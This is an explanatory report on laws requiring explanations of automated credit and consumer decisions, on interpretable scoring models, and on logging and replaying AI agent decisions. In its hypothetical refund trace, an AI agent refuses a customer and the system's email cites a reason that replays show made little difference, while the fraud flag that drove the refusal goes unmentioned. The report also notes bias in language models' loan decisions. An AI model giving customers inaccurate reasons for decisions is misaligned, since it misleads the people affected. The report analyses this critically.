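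The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In April 2026 it issued a final rule amending Regulation B. The proposal for that rule dealt mainly with discrimination, including whether a lender is liable for a neutral policy that harms a protected group. The final rule left the notice duty in place.

The withdrawal of the two circulars left in place the duty they interpreted. A lender whose model cannot be explained still has to name the factors that the model actually scored. Lenders no longer have the agency's view on how specific a reason must be or how carefully they should check an approximate explanation. The CFPB may also be less inclined to pursue them, but applicants can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act themselves, so a lender's risk does not depend only on CFPB enforcement.

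### What credit reports add

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a business makes an adverse decision partly or wholly because of a consumer report, such as a credit file or a score bought from an agency. The Act also covers decisions outside lending. An insurer that raises a premium because of a credit file has to send a notice, and so does a bank that refuses to open an account because a specialist agency reported past overdrafts.

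The notice must identify the agency, explain that the agency did not make the decision, and tell the consumer that she can get a free copy of her file within 60 days and dispute errors in it. If the business used a credit score, it must disclose the score, its date and supplier, the range of possible scores, and the key factors that lowered the score. The notice normally lists at most four factors, in order of their effect on her score. A borrower approved on materially worse terms than other customers may be entitled to a separate risk-based pricing notice.

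The key factors explain the score, not the decision. Suppose an applicant has a mediocre score because her credit cards are near their limits, and the lender refuses her because she started her job last month. The lender can correctly list the card balances as key factors, but she may well read them as the reasons for the refusal. Regulation B requires the lender to name her short employment as well. Under the regulation's interpretation, telling her that the lender used a credit report is no substitute for giving the specific reasons.

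The two Acts work best together. If an applicant's file lists a stranger's default, the lender's notice under Regulation B should mention a past default, which she knows she never had. The credit reporting notice tells her which agency holds the file. Neither notice has to identify the particular entry, but she can find it in her free copy of the file.

### California

In September 2025, California approved regulations on automated decision-making technology under its consumer privacy law. Businesses that use the technology must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, and they define substantial replacement as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Earlier drafts also covered tools that only helped a person decide, so summaries written before the approval can overstate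 what the rules cover.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a three-part test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A loan officer who always follows the score fails this test, much as she would under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The rules apply to "significant decisions", which provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare, but not insurance. They cover only businesses subject to the privacy law. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business is subject to it if it has roughly $28 million in annual revenue, holds data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or gets more than half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

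Before using the technology, a covered business must describe it, including the categories of personal data that affect the output. After a decision, the consumer can ask for access, and the business must explain in plain language the specific purpose for which it used the technology, the logic, and the outcome. The explanation of the logic must enable her to understand how the technology processed *her* information to generate an output about her. It "may include" the parameters and the output. The explanation of the outcome must cover how the business used the output to reach its decision. A business may withhold trade secrets and information that would weaken its defences against fraud.

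As written, this comes close to *Dun & Bradstreet*, since describing a process other than the one used would not help the consumer understand what happened to her own data. But there is no duty to rank factors or name principal reasons, and no explanation is owed until she asks for one.

Coverage of lending also has a large gap. The regulations list loans and bank accounts among significant decisions, but the privacy law itself exempts personal data covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes most of what a consumer gives a lender when applying for a loan. The law also exempts much of the activity that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates. A tenant rejected by a large landlord's software may therefore get more from the access right than a borrower does.

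### Colorado's statute

Colorado passed the country's first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The new law covers financial services, insurance, housing, employment, education, healthcare and essential government services, whatever the size of the business.

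The statute applies if the software's output "materially influences" the decision, even if a person makes the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. If a bank employee decides partly based on a score, the customer may be covered in Colorado but have no claim in California. Colorado's law does not cover a tool that only summarises documents for the employee.

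Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must send the consumer a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. It must also explain her rights to correct data and seek human review, and give her a simple way to request further details. These include the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The deployer owes these details only to the extent that the developer supplies the necessary information. A developer must tell the deployer if it withholds information, and a deployer must tell the consumer if it withholds a trade secret.

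Under the statute, activities relating to fraud-prevention technology or anti-money-laundering controls are not consequential decisions. A bank therefore probably owes no disclosure when it closes an account because software flagged it for fraud, but probably does when it closes one because a model predicted the customer would be unprofitable. The law also excludes content moderation, advertising and product recommendations. Insurers covered by Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as complying with this statute in their insurance business, so most policyholders will have to look to that separate law instead.

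Colorado lets creditors use a notice under the federal credit laws as the Colorado disclosure if it also contains what Colorado requires, so a lender can usually add a few lines to a letter it already sends.

The statute entitles the consumer only to a description of the decision and the technology's role, not to the principal reasons for it. A human reviewer, however, must be able to understand the "principal factors" behind the output. The legislature left the content of the disclosure for the attorney general to specify by rule.

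### The August draft

The attorney general's first draft of the rules went much further than the statute. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, dated 11 August 2026, would have required the disclosure to give the principal reasons for the adverse outcome, specifically and accurately. The deployer would also have had to disclose any inference the technology had made about the consumer and the data behind it, any score it had given her, and any factor that triggered an automatic denial.

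Much of this resembles Regulation B, including the rejection of "internal standards or policies" as a reason. The draft also covered decisions that federal law does not. In one example, a bank uses software to decide which overdue credit card debts to send to collectors. Regulation B does not treat that as adverse action, because the customer is already behind on the account. Under the draft, the bank would have had to tell her that it had used her location, credit score and payment history to infer how likely she was to repay.

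Under two clauses, a deployer would have broken the law if it could not explain how the technology influenced the decision or used the consumer's data, or if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons for the decision. This was close to the position the CFPB had taken in its 2022 circular and withdrawn the year before. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, explained that an employer could not use a tool for Colorado decisions if the vendor could not produce the principal reasons behind an individual output.

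The draft was less strict about how specific a reason should be. It accepted "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough, and one of its model notices cited "financial information contained in your bank statements". A consumer could read that and still not know whether the problem was her income, an overdraft or a payment to a casino.

### What Colorado adopted

The department circulated an interim draft on 6 October and held its hearing on 26 October. Industry objected to several of the disclosure duties. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that deployers could not feasibly name every source of personal data, and that disclosing final scores could help people reverse-engineer a model. The Chamber wanted deployers to disclose categories of source rather than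 individual sources. Categories would be easier for deployers to provide, but a consumer with a wrong entry in her file needs to know which company supplied it. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two other advocacy groups in asking for stronger rules.

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection in the definition of financial services. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, describes a disclosure within 30 days that explains the tool's role, and a further 15 days to answer a request for more information. Staney does not mention the August clauses on principal reasons or on inability to explain. The department revised and renumbered the rules between August and November, so a deployer should check Rule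 7 of the adopted text before treating either clause as law. Staney also notes that the adopted rules are not yet final.

The adopted rules presume that the technology materially influenced a decision if it produced a score, ranking or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed that output before or while deciding. The deployer can rebut this presumption with evidence that the decision-maker had the time, authority and expertise to analyse substantial other information, and did so. Evidence that the deployer has departed from the technology's output also helps.

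Crenshaw had objected to the interim version of the presumption, which applied when the output was "consistent with the outcome". A trained reviewer may agree with the software for independent reasons, so agreement alone does not show that it influenced her. That is logically correct, but only the deployer has records of how its employee reached the decision, so it seems fair to ask it for the evidence. The presumption settles only whether the law covers the decision. A deployer that fails to rebut it still has to work out what role the output played.

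Litigation may delay enforcement. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 law, and Tech Jack Solutions reports that the attorney general agreed to a stay on 27 April, before the replacement passed. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, describes enforcement of the new Act as suspended too, and Staney reports that the hold lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. Because the hold affects only enforcement, deployers' duties should still begin on 1 January. Only the attorney general can enforce them. Until 2030, the office must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation first, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

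### Accurate reasons, or only the software's role?

Suppose a Colorado lender's software rejects an applicant because of a stranger's default, but the lender's notice lists her debts as the reason. The lender has violated Regulation B, even if her debts were also a principal reason, because the notice omits the default. Of the laws in force or about to take effect, Regulation B most clearly requires the explanation of an individual decision to be accurate.

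The credit reporting notice has to be accurate about her score. If it lists a default among the key factors, she can see that it doesn't match the reason the lender gave her, although the mismatch alone would not prove that reason false. California's access right, where it applies, requires a true account of how the technology processed her data. The business would struggle to give one without mentioning the default, but it has more freedom over how much detail to include.

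Colorado's statute requires the least. The lender could comply by truthfully telling her that software scored her application and that it refuses everyone below a cut-off. She would then know the software's role but not what lowered her score. This hardly matters in a credit case, because Regulation B already entitles her to the reasons. But Regulation B does not apply if a bank closes her checking account. In that case, whether she gets an accurate reason in Colorado or only a description of the software depends on what the adopted rules kept from the August draft.

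## Choosing a decision system whose decisions can be explained

A deployer's choice of decision system affects how easily it can give accurate reasons for its decisions. It can use a model simple enough for a person to follow from the data to the result, and take the reasons directly from the calculation. Or it can use an opaque model, often called a *black box*, with a separate program to explain the results. Lenders choose opaque models mostly because they expect better predictions.

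### Models that a person can read

A *scorecard* gives an applicant points for each fact about her and adds them up. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, describes scorecards as linear models whose points show how much each factor counts and in which direction. SCHUFA, the German credit agency whose scores were the subject of the 2023 ruling, introduced a new scorecard in March 2026. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists its twelve criteria and the points for each. The table below applies them to an imaginary applicant whose file wrongly includes a stranger's default, settled a few months ago.

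| Criterion | Possible points | Her file | Her points | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | One, settled under a year ago | 100 | 164 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Over 20 years | 69 | 0 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | Over 15 years | 81 | 0 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Three months | 0 | 94 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | No credit line | 36 | 0 |
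| Enquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past year | 0–117 | None | 117 | 0 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past year | 0–99 | One | 99 | 0 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past year | 0–66 | None | 66 | 0 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 | 0 |
| Record on instalment loans | 0–19 | No loan | 9 | 10 |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | None | 0 | 55 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 | 0 |
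| **Total** | **100–999** | | **676** | **323** |

Suppose a lender refuses everyone who scores below 775, and an applicant scores 676, which is 99 points short. Her default lowered her score by 164 points, so without it she would have scored 840 and passed. Her recent move lowered it by 94 points and her lack of a mortgage by 55, so regaining either amount alone would not have been enough. Anyone with her file and the scoring table can check this.

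The order of the reasons still depends on the reference profile, which here is someone with full marks. If the lender compared her with a typical applicant, who may not have a mortgage either, her lack of a mortgage could drop off the list.

SCHUFA also applies a rule before it adds up any points. If a file shows an unsettled default, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells the company about the default instead. An applicant refused on that basis needs an explanation of the rule, because the points did not affect the decision.

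A *rule list* is a short, ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits decides the case. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, then for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. For a 30-year-old with five earlier offences, only the third rule fits, so the number of offences explains the prediction.

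A program called CORELS derived those rules from Florida data. It searches for the list with the lowest value of *error rate + λ × number of rules*, where λ is a penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. On the same data, the three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use and that takes in more than 130 factors.

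An *additive model* gives each factor its own curve. The curve for income might climb steeply up to £30,000 and then flatten out. To score an applicant, the software finds the height of each curve at her value for that factor and adds the heights. If her income contributes +0.4, her card balances −0.9 and a default −1.3, the total is −1.8, and the default lowered her score the most. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes a well-known version from Microsoft Research, the explainable boosting machine, which learns its curves from data and provides exact explanations of individual predictions. Separate curves cannot capture combinations of factors, so if high debts matter only for people in new jobs, the developer has to add a term for the two factors together.

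### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that businesses and public bodies should use readable models for high-stakes decisions. If a separate explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, nobody would need the opaque model, because they could use the explanation to make the decisions. An explanation of an opaque model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of people, it is wrong for the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell whether she is one of them.

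An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model does not use race.

Complicated models also create more opportunities for mistakes in the data. Rudin considers a form with 130 entries where staff mistype 1% of them. If the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. A defendant could check three rules against his own record much more easily than he could check 130 entries.

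The claim that explanations "must be wrong" applies to explanations that try to imitate the whole of an opaque model, but it is too broad if it covers every statement about the model. A counterfactual explanation can be true because it doesn't try to do this. If the model approves the woman's application once the lender removes the stranger's default, it is true that she would have got the loan without that default.

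Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Rudin also offers a weaker proposal, which would require businesses that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Douglas would go further than both and limit fully automated decisions to readable models, while accepting that these models tend to be less accurate. Neither the GDPR nor Regulation B requires any of this. Rudin's weaker proposal seems the easiest to defend, because it would make a lender find out how much accuracy it gains from a black box before relying on one.

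### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data organised into meaningful columns such as income and debts. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the errors they found in the data.

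The evidence on credit is less favourable to readable models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues, who compared 41 methods on several credit datasets. Ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. They therefore ranked 3 to 5 more of every hundred such pairs correctly. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a 2021 comparison in which two kinds of ensemble, XGBoost and random forests, consistently performed best.

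A gap of that size could matter to a large lender and to applicants, because a less accurate model may turn away more people who would have repaid. But the gap may come partly from comparing ensembles with models that allow only straight-line effects. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* reports that the explainable boosting machine is about as accurate as XGBoost. One hybrid, penalised logistic tree regression, takes effects found by decision trees and adds them as extra terms to an ordinary weighted sum. A lender can train a readable model and an opaque one on its own past loans and measure the difference in accuracy.

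Readable models also take more work to build. Rudin concedes that finding a good short rule list or scorecard is a hard computational problem, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it. Companies that charge for each prediction also have a reason to keep their models secret, since few customers would pay for three rules they could apply themselves.

A simple formula doesn't help much if nobody can explain its inputs. For example, a lender's scorecard might subtract 60 points from applicants whom another program has placed in "customer segment 7". The lender can truthfully report the deduction, but an applicant still won't know what she did to lose the points.

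A model can also be too large for people to follow. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about five to nine items at once, and mentions rule-based models that use 200 conditions where five would do. SCHUFA's older scores used logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors. But Blasek (2025) counts more than 250 criteria behind its six industry scores, over 100 of them described as partly hard to explain.

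### What can an applicant learn from an explanation?

Even an accurate explanation of one decision may reveal nothing about how the model treats anyone else. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove this for several common explanation methods. They start with what a refused applicant already knows about the type of model, for example that it is a decision tree. The refusal rules out every tree that would have approved her, and the explanation may rule out more trees.

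They call an explanation *informative* if there is some chance that, for a random sample of other cases, it rules out a pattern of results that the refusal alone left possible. For almost every finite group of other applicants, an explanation that fails this low bar rules out no more patterns of results than the refusal already did.

| Type of explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
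|---|---|---|
| Gradient: how the score responds to tiny changes in each input | Any smooth function | Slopes are limited and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP: each factor's share of the score | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor: a rule under which most cases get the same result | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
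| Counterfactual: a case with the opposite result | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the case is the nearest one with the opposite result |

The proofs rely on how flexible these models are. Someone could take a model that treats other applicants in almost any way and alter it in tiny regions until it produced exactly the explanation that this applicant received. She therefore cannot tell from her explanation whether she is dealing with the altered model or the real one. Giving her more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them, under the minor condition that the anchors don't overlap.

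The theorems assume data in columns, spread continuously over the possible values. They also assume that the software computes every explanation exactly, so dishonest lenders and poor estimates don't cause the problem. In practice, programs that look for counterfactuals usually find a nearby case without proving that it is the nearest, so they belong on the uninformative side of the table.

An explanation can be faithful but uninformative. For an additive model, SHAP gives each factor's exact contribution relative to the average, but Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative if the model's curves can be trees of any depth. An applicant could correctly learn that a default lowered her score by 1.3 without learning how much a two-year-old default would have lowered it. The theorems therefore matter less for a notice that only gives the reasons for one refusal than for advice about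 what to do next.

The results also consider only what an explanation establishes with certainty. An explanation counts as informative if it rules out a model, but not if it only makes one unlikely, and Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to future work. They don't measure how much an informative explanation tells anyone. SHAP counts as informative even for a tree with a depth limit of 20, which can have more than a million endpoints. They also leave the case of language models open.

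Companies should tell the people they refuse how simple the model is, as well as why they were refused. If a lender uses a shallow decision tree but doesn't say so, the applicant has to allow for the possibility that the model is much more complicated. A published scorecard avoids this problem because the applicant can work out the result for any other set of facts.

### A language model that reads and a rule that decides

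Loan applications often come with payslips, bank statements and letters, which a scorecard cannot use directly. A lender could have a language model read the documents and fill in a short form, then apply a written rule to the form. For example, the rule might refuse anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of income.

Suppose the language model enters a monthly income of £1,900 and debt payments of £820. The payments come to 43% of income, so the lender refuses her under the rule. The lender can explain that step exactly, but it can't explain in the same way why the model entered £1,900. Perhaps her statements show £2,300 and the model left out £400 from regular freelance work. With the correct figure, her debt payments would be 36% of her income and she would pass.

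The lender can require the model to cite the page and line behind each entry, so that an employee or the applicant can check the entry against the document. For a plain fact, it is usually enough to know whether the figure is right, even though the citation doesn't show why the model chose it. Missing evidence is harder to notice. If an agent decides which records to request, a complete form doesn't show which records it never requested. Even a 1% error rate per entry means that a twelve-entry form will contain a mistake about 11% of the time.

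The form should record facts rather than judgements. If it has an entry for "job stability" and the language model writes "low", the model has made most of the decision and the rule only applies it. A stability rating could also let in the kind of religious bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found in language models' loan decisions. Asking the model to justify the rating doesn't solve this, because a model's explanations of its own outputs are unreliable. A sensible test is whether two people with the same documents would fill in the entry the same way.

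### SCHUFA simplifies its score

Before the redesign, SCHUFA had more than 50 scores for different industries and customers. Since 2006 it had also shown consumers a separate "basic score", which they could check before applying for a loan, but its chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, said that this score did not play a role in decisions, according to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*.

SCHUFA kept logistic regression for the new score and rejected complex AI because it would be harder to explain. It set out to remove interactions between factors as far as possible, and favoured factors whose effect runs in one direction, such as the number of recent loans. Newer data would have made the score significantly better at identifying risky borrowers, but SCHUFA expected to lose that gain by dropping factors that were hard to explain, leaving the new score about as accurate as the old one. heise online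 does not report how large the gain would have been.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), collects consumer complaints from March to May 2026. The federation's advisers picked out striking cases, so the report can't show how common the complaints are. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts objected to his score of 695. None of the twelve criteria measures savings, so even a faithful explanation of his score would seem absurd to him.

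Other people wanted to know why their rating had fallen when SCHUFA switched systems. They cannot learn this from the new scorecard, because the old score used different criteria. But some complaints suggest that the redesign is working, because people could see the criteria they were challenging. One consumer objected to losing points for switching providers, and another asked what a flat had to do with finances.

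A bigger problem is that lenders may not be using the score that consumers see. SCHUFA says individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time, but Jäger reports that only about a quarter of its business customers were to use it at first, rising to half by the end of 2026, and that banks would not adopt it before 2028. In September, ntv's *Bericht* (2026) covered an investigation that accused SCHUFA of working with "invisible" scores. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) says that companies can request additional credit data, and that SCHUFA rejects the criticism. If a bank refuses the woman on the basis of an older score, the breakdown of her 676 points does not explain the refusal.

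Since 20 November 2026, German law has required SCHUFA to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf, *Schufa*, 2026). Before the change, vzbv asked whether the new rules would reliably cover every external credit score. The courts are still working out how much SCHUFA must explain. In October, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the rulings in four cases on this question and sent the cases back to Dresden (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026).

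## Recording each decision as it is made

A loan officer who refuses an application can be asked later what she looked at, but when software refuses one with no person involved, nobody can answer that question unless the deployer kept a record. Even a simple scorecard like SCHUFA's needs one. Its points table can explain a score of 676 exactly, but only to someone who has both the table and the applicant's file as they were when the score was calculated. If the agency has since removed the stranger's default from the file, the same calculation gives 840, which doesn't explain the refusal.

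The software should write the record as it makes each decision, and store it where staff can add entries but can't change old ones. Otherwise an applicant can't tell whether somebody changed the reasons after she complained.

### What to keep

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Input values as the system received them | Staff check today's data, which may differ |
| The source of each value and when it arrived | Nobody can trace a wrong entry to the company that supplied it |
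| Versions of the model, the written rules and the prompt | Staff explain the decision using a system that did not make it |
| The cut-off in force | Nobody can tell whether a score of 590 was a pass or a fail that day |
| The output before anyone rounds or rewords it | Only the letter to the consumer survives |
| Any rule or person that overrode the output | The lender explains the score when a rule decided the case |
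| The action taken and the notice sent | Nobody can compare the stated reasons with the evidence |

The input values are easy to record incorrectly. If an applicant leaves the income box blank and the software fills in an average of £2,100 before scoring her, a copy of her form won't show the value the model used. The *prompt*, the instructions a deployer gives a language model, also needs a version number, because adding one sentence to it can change decisions as much as replacing the model can.

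An agent gathers much of its own evidence, so the deployer also has to keep the documents the agent retrieved, its *tool calls* (requests to other programs, such as an order database) and their results, and any messages from other agents. The deployer should save the text of each document, since a link to the refund policy will open whatever version is current. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for a chain of records from the source data to the effect of the action, with one entry for every handoff between agents. They also distinguish a model's output from the agent's decision and the action that follows. A model can output "approve", but the customer won't be paid if a later rule blocks the payment.

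### A refused refund, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund a £140 coat. The shop's agent handles the request alone and leaves this *trace*, or ordered log of its steps:

1. 09:14:02. The customer writes that the coat never arrived.
2. 09:14:03. The agent looks up the order. The carrier's status is "delivered".
3. 09:14:05. The agent retrieves version 12 of the refund policy, which tells it to consider proof of delivery and any fraud flag.
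4. 09:14:06. The agent asks a second agent, which checks for refund abuse, about the account.
5. 09:14:08. The second agent replies: "High risk: four refund claims in 90 days."
6. 09:14:11. The first agent's output is "Refuse".
7. 09:14:11. A fixed rule sends refunds above £500 to an employee. It does not apply here.
8. 09:14:12. The shop's system closes the request and emails the customer that the carrier delivered her parcel.

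The shop can safely tell the customer that a fraud check flagged her account before the refusal, that the carrier's status was "delivered", and that no employee looked at the request. If the log includes every tool call, the shop can also tell her that the agent never requested a delivery photo from the carrier.

The shop can't use this log to tell the customer that she made four refund claims. The log records only that the second agent reported four, and two of them might belong to another customer at her address. To find out, the shop needs the second agent's own record, including the claims it counted.

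The log also doesn't support the reason in the email. The agent had both the delivery status and the fraud flag when it refused, and either or both could have led to the refusal. The log shows even less about why the model gave the flag whatever weight it did. If the agent wrote out its reasoning first, the shop should keep that text, but treat it as another output of the model, not as proof of what caused the refusal.

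A trace establishes the reason for a decision when a fixed rule made it. If ordinary code refused every refund on a flagged account, a record of the rule, the flag and the result would be enough to explain the refusal. The shop would still need to check that the flag was right.

### Replaying the decision

The shop can investigate why the system made a decision by *replaying* it, which means running the system again on the recorded inputs. If the result is different, the record may be incomplete. After this check, the shop can change one input, for example by removing the fraud flag, and see whether the result changes. Tests of whether an explanation is faithful often rely on such reruns.

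This works well for a scorecard, which gives the same total every time. It can fail with an agent, partly because language models usually choose each word partly at random from the likely ones, so two runs on the same request can produce different outputs. A deployer can reduce this randomness, but a hosted model may still vary a little because the provider processes requests in different batches, which causes small rounding differences.

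The developer may also have updated the model without changing its name. In that case, the replay tests a different model from the one that processed the customer's request, and a matching result proves little about the original decision.

Outside data changes too. If the replay looks up the order again, the carrier's status may now be "returned to depot". The shop can avoid this by giving the agent the saved answers from the original lookups, which is a good reason to save them in full. But if the shop alters an input, the agent may request data it didn't request the first time, and the shop will have no saved answer. The shop also has to disconnect the payment and email systems, or the replay could send the customer a second refusal.

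Replay could become a legal duty as well as a test. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft would have required a deployer to repeat the decision process with the correct data if a consumer corrected her data and asked for reconsideration. If the model has changed since the original decision, a new result might come from the correction or from the update. Running the old and corrected data through the same version would show whether the correction changes the result.

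### When the same request gets different answers

Suppose the shop saved everything and can still use the original model version. It replays the refund request 100 times as recorded, then 100 times with each of two changes.

| Request | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 70 | 30 |
| Fraud flag removed | 10 | 90 |
| Carrier status changed to "in transit", flag kept | 66 | 34 |

Removing the flag cuts refusals by 60 percentage points, while changing the delivery status cuts them by four, a difference small enough to appear often by chance in samples of 100. The email therefore cited the delivery status, which made little or no difference, and omitted the flag.

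"We refused because of the fraud flag" is also not quite accurate, since the system approved the same request 30 times with the flag in place. A faithful explanation would report both facts, perhaps like this: "A fraud check flagged your account, which made a refusal much more likely. Our system does not always give the same answer to the same request. When we repeated yours, it refused about 70% of the time." The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%, so the shop shouldn't give a more precise figure than "about 70%".

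None of the laws on explanations mentions this problem directly. The Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied" arguably covers it, because the procedure the business applied includes chance. The customer might reasonably ask why chance should decide her refund. The shop could run each request five times and take the majority result, but at these odds it would still approve her request about 16% of the time. It seems better to have a person review the case when the runs disagree.

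The original output has to stay on file whatever the replays show. Replays measure how the system tends to respond, and a replay that ends in approval doesn't mean the shop originally approved the refund.

### How long the law requires records

| Law | Who must keep records | What they must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | Six months |
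| Regulation B | Creditors | The application, information used to evaluate it, and the notice | 25 months after telling the applicant the result |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Deployers | Records needed to show compliance | Three years after the decision |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Developers | Records needed to show compliance, including version identifiers, changelogs and update notices | Three years after creating the record |

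The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. For systems on the Annex III list, this duty starts on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, which reproduces the law, lists the purposes as identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting monitoring after the system goes on sale, and monitoring its operation. These purposes do not include explaining a decision to a consumer, so a log could satisfy Article 12 and still lack the input values behind a refusal.

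The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* notes that the deployer must keep logs for a period that suits the system's use, and for at least six months. That minimum is short, because a consumer can ask for an explanation under the GDPR after six months, and a deployer that has deleted its logs may have nothing accurate to tell her. The GDPR forbids businesses to keep personal data for longer than they need it. But a business that may have to justify a refusal has a good reason to keep the evidence while the consumer can still challenge the decision, provided the business limits who can see that evidence.

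Regulation B is more concrete. Its text on BankersOnline requires a creditor to keep the application and "any other written or recorded information used in evaluating" it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* allows a creditor that decides mechanically, using only items it entered into a computer, to keep those items instead of the whole written application. This preserves the system's inputs, but neither text expressly requires the creditor to keep the model, its version number or the cut-off. Without these, the inputs may not explain the result.

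An applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the ordinary retention period for records is 25 months. A lender that deletes its file at that point may later have to defend a refusal it can no longer reconstruct.

Colorado's retention period is the longest of the three, but the statute is vague about what the records must contain. A deployer's records "may include" version identifiers and changelogs, and the statute does not list input values or outputs. Developers and deployers must each keep records for three years, but their periods start at different times. If a developer documents a model in January 2027 and a lender uses it to refuse someone in June 2029, the developer can delete the documentation in January 2030, about two and a half years before the lender's period ends. The lender should therefore save a copy.

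### When the developer holds the evidence

Many deployers rent their models, so the developer may be the only company that knows which version ran or how it produced the score. Under the AI Act, a developer has to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The deployer's duty has the same limit, so if the logs are on the developer's servers, the deployer may have no duty to keep them and no copy to consult.

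Colorado's statute requires developers to share more information with deployers. A developer must describe the system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and explain how to monitor the system and review its decisions. It must also provide the information deployers reasonably need for their disclosures to consumers. When it makes a *material update*, a change likely to affect the outputs or the intended use, it must notify deployers, but only "within a reasonable time", so a deployer could make thousands of decisions with an updated model before learning of the change.

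These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology to influence such decisions, or agreed to that use in a contract. If a lender builds its own agent on a general-purpose language model, the model's developer may have no duties to the lender under the statute.

The August draft said developers should include, where appropriate, instructions for working out the reasoning and main factors behind a particular output. Those instructions would be more useful to an applicant who was refused than a general description of the training data. A developer that withheld information would have had to cite its legal authority for doing so and, if it was protecting a trade secret, find another way to meet the statute's requirements. Companies that built products on someone else's model would have had to collect the original developer's documentation and pass it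 on.

The draft was stricter with deployers, who would have broken the law if they could not explain a decision. Crenshaw says October's interim version presumed that a deployer knew the source of any information its vendor used on its behalf, including sources further up the chain. Crenshaw called this unworkable and asked the state to accept categories of source instead, or at least to let deployers name only their direct data supplier. A small lender probably can't trace every source behind a score it buys, so the duty would be fairer if developers had to list the sources when they supplied the score.

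California's access right creates the same problem, because a business that receives only "approve" or "decline" from its vendor can't explain how the technology processed the consumer's data.

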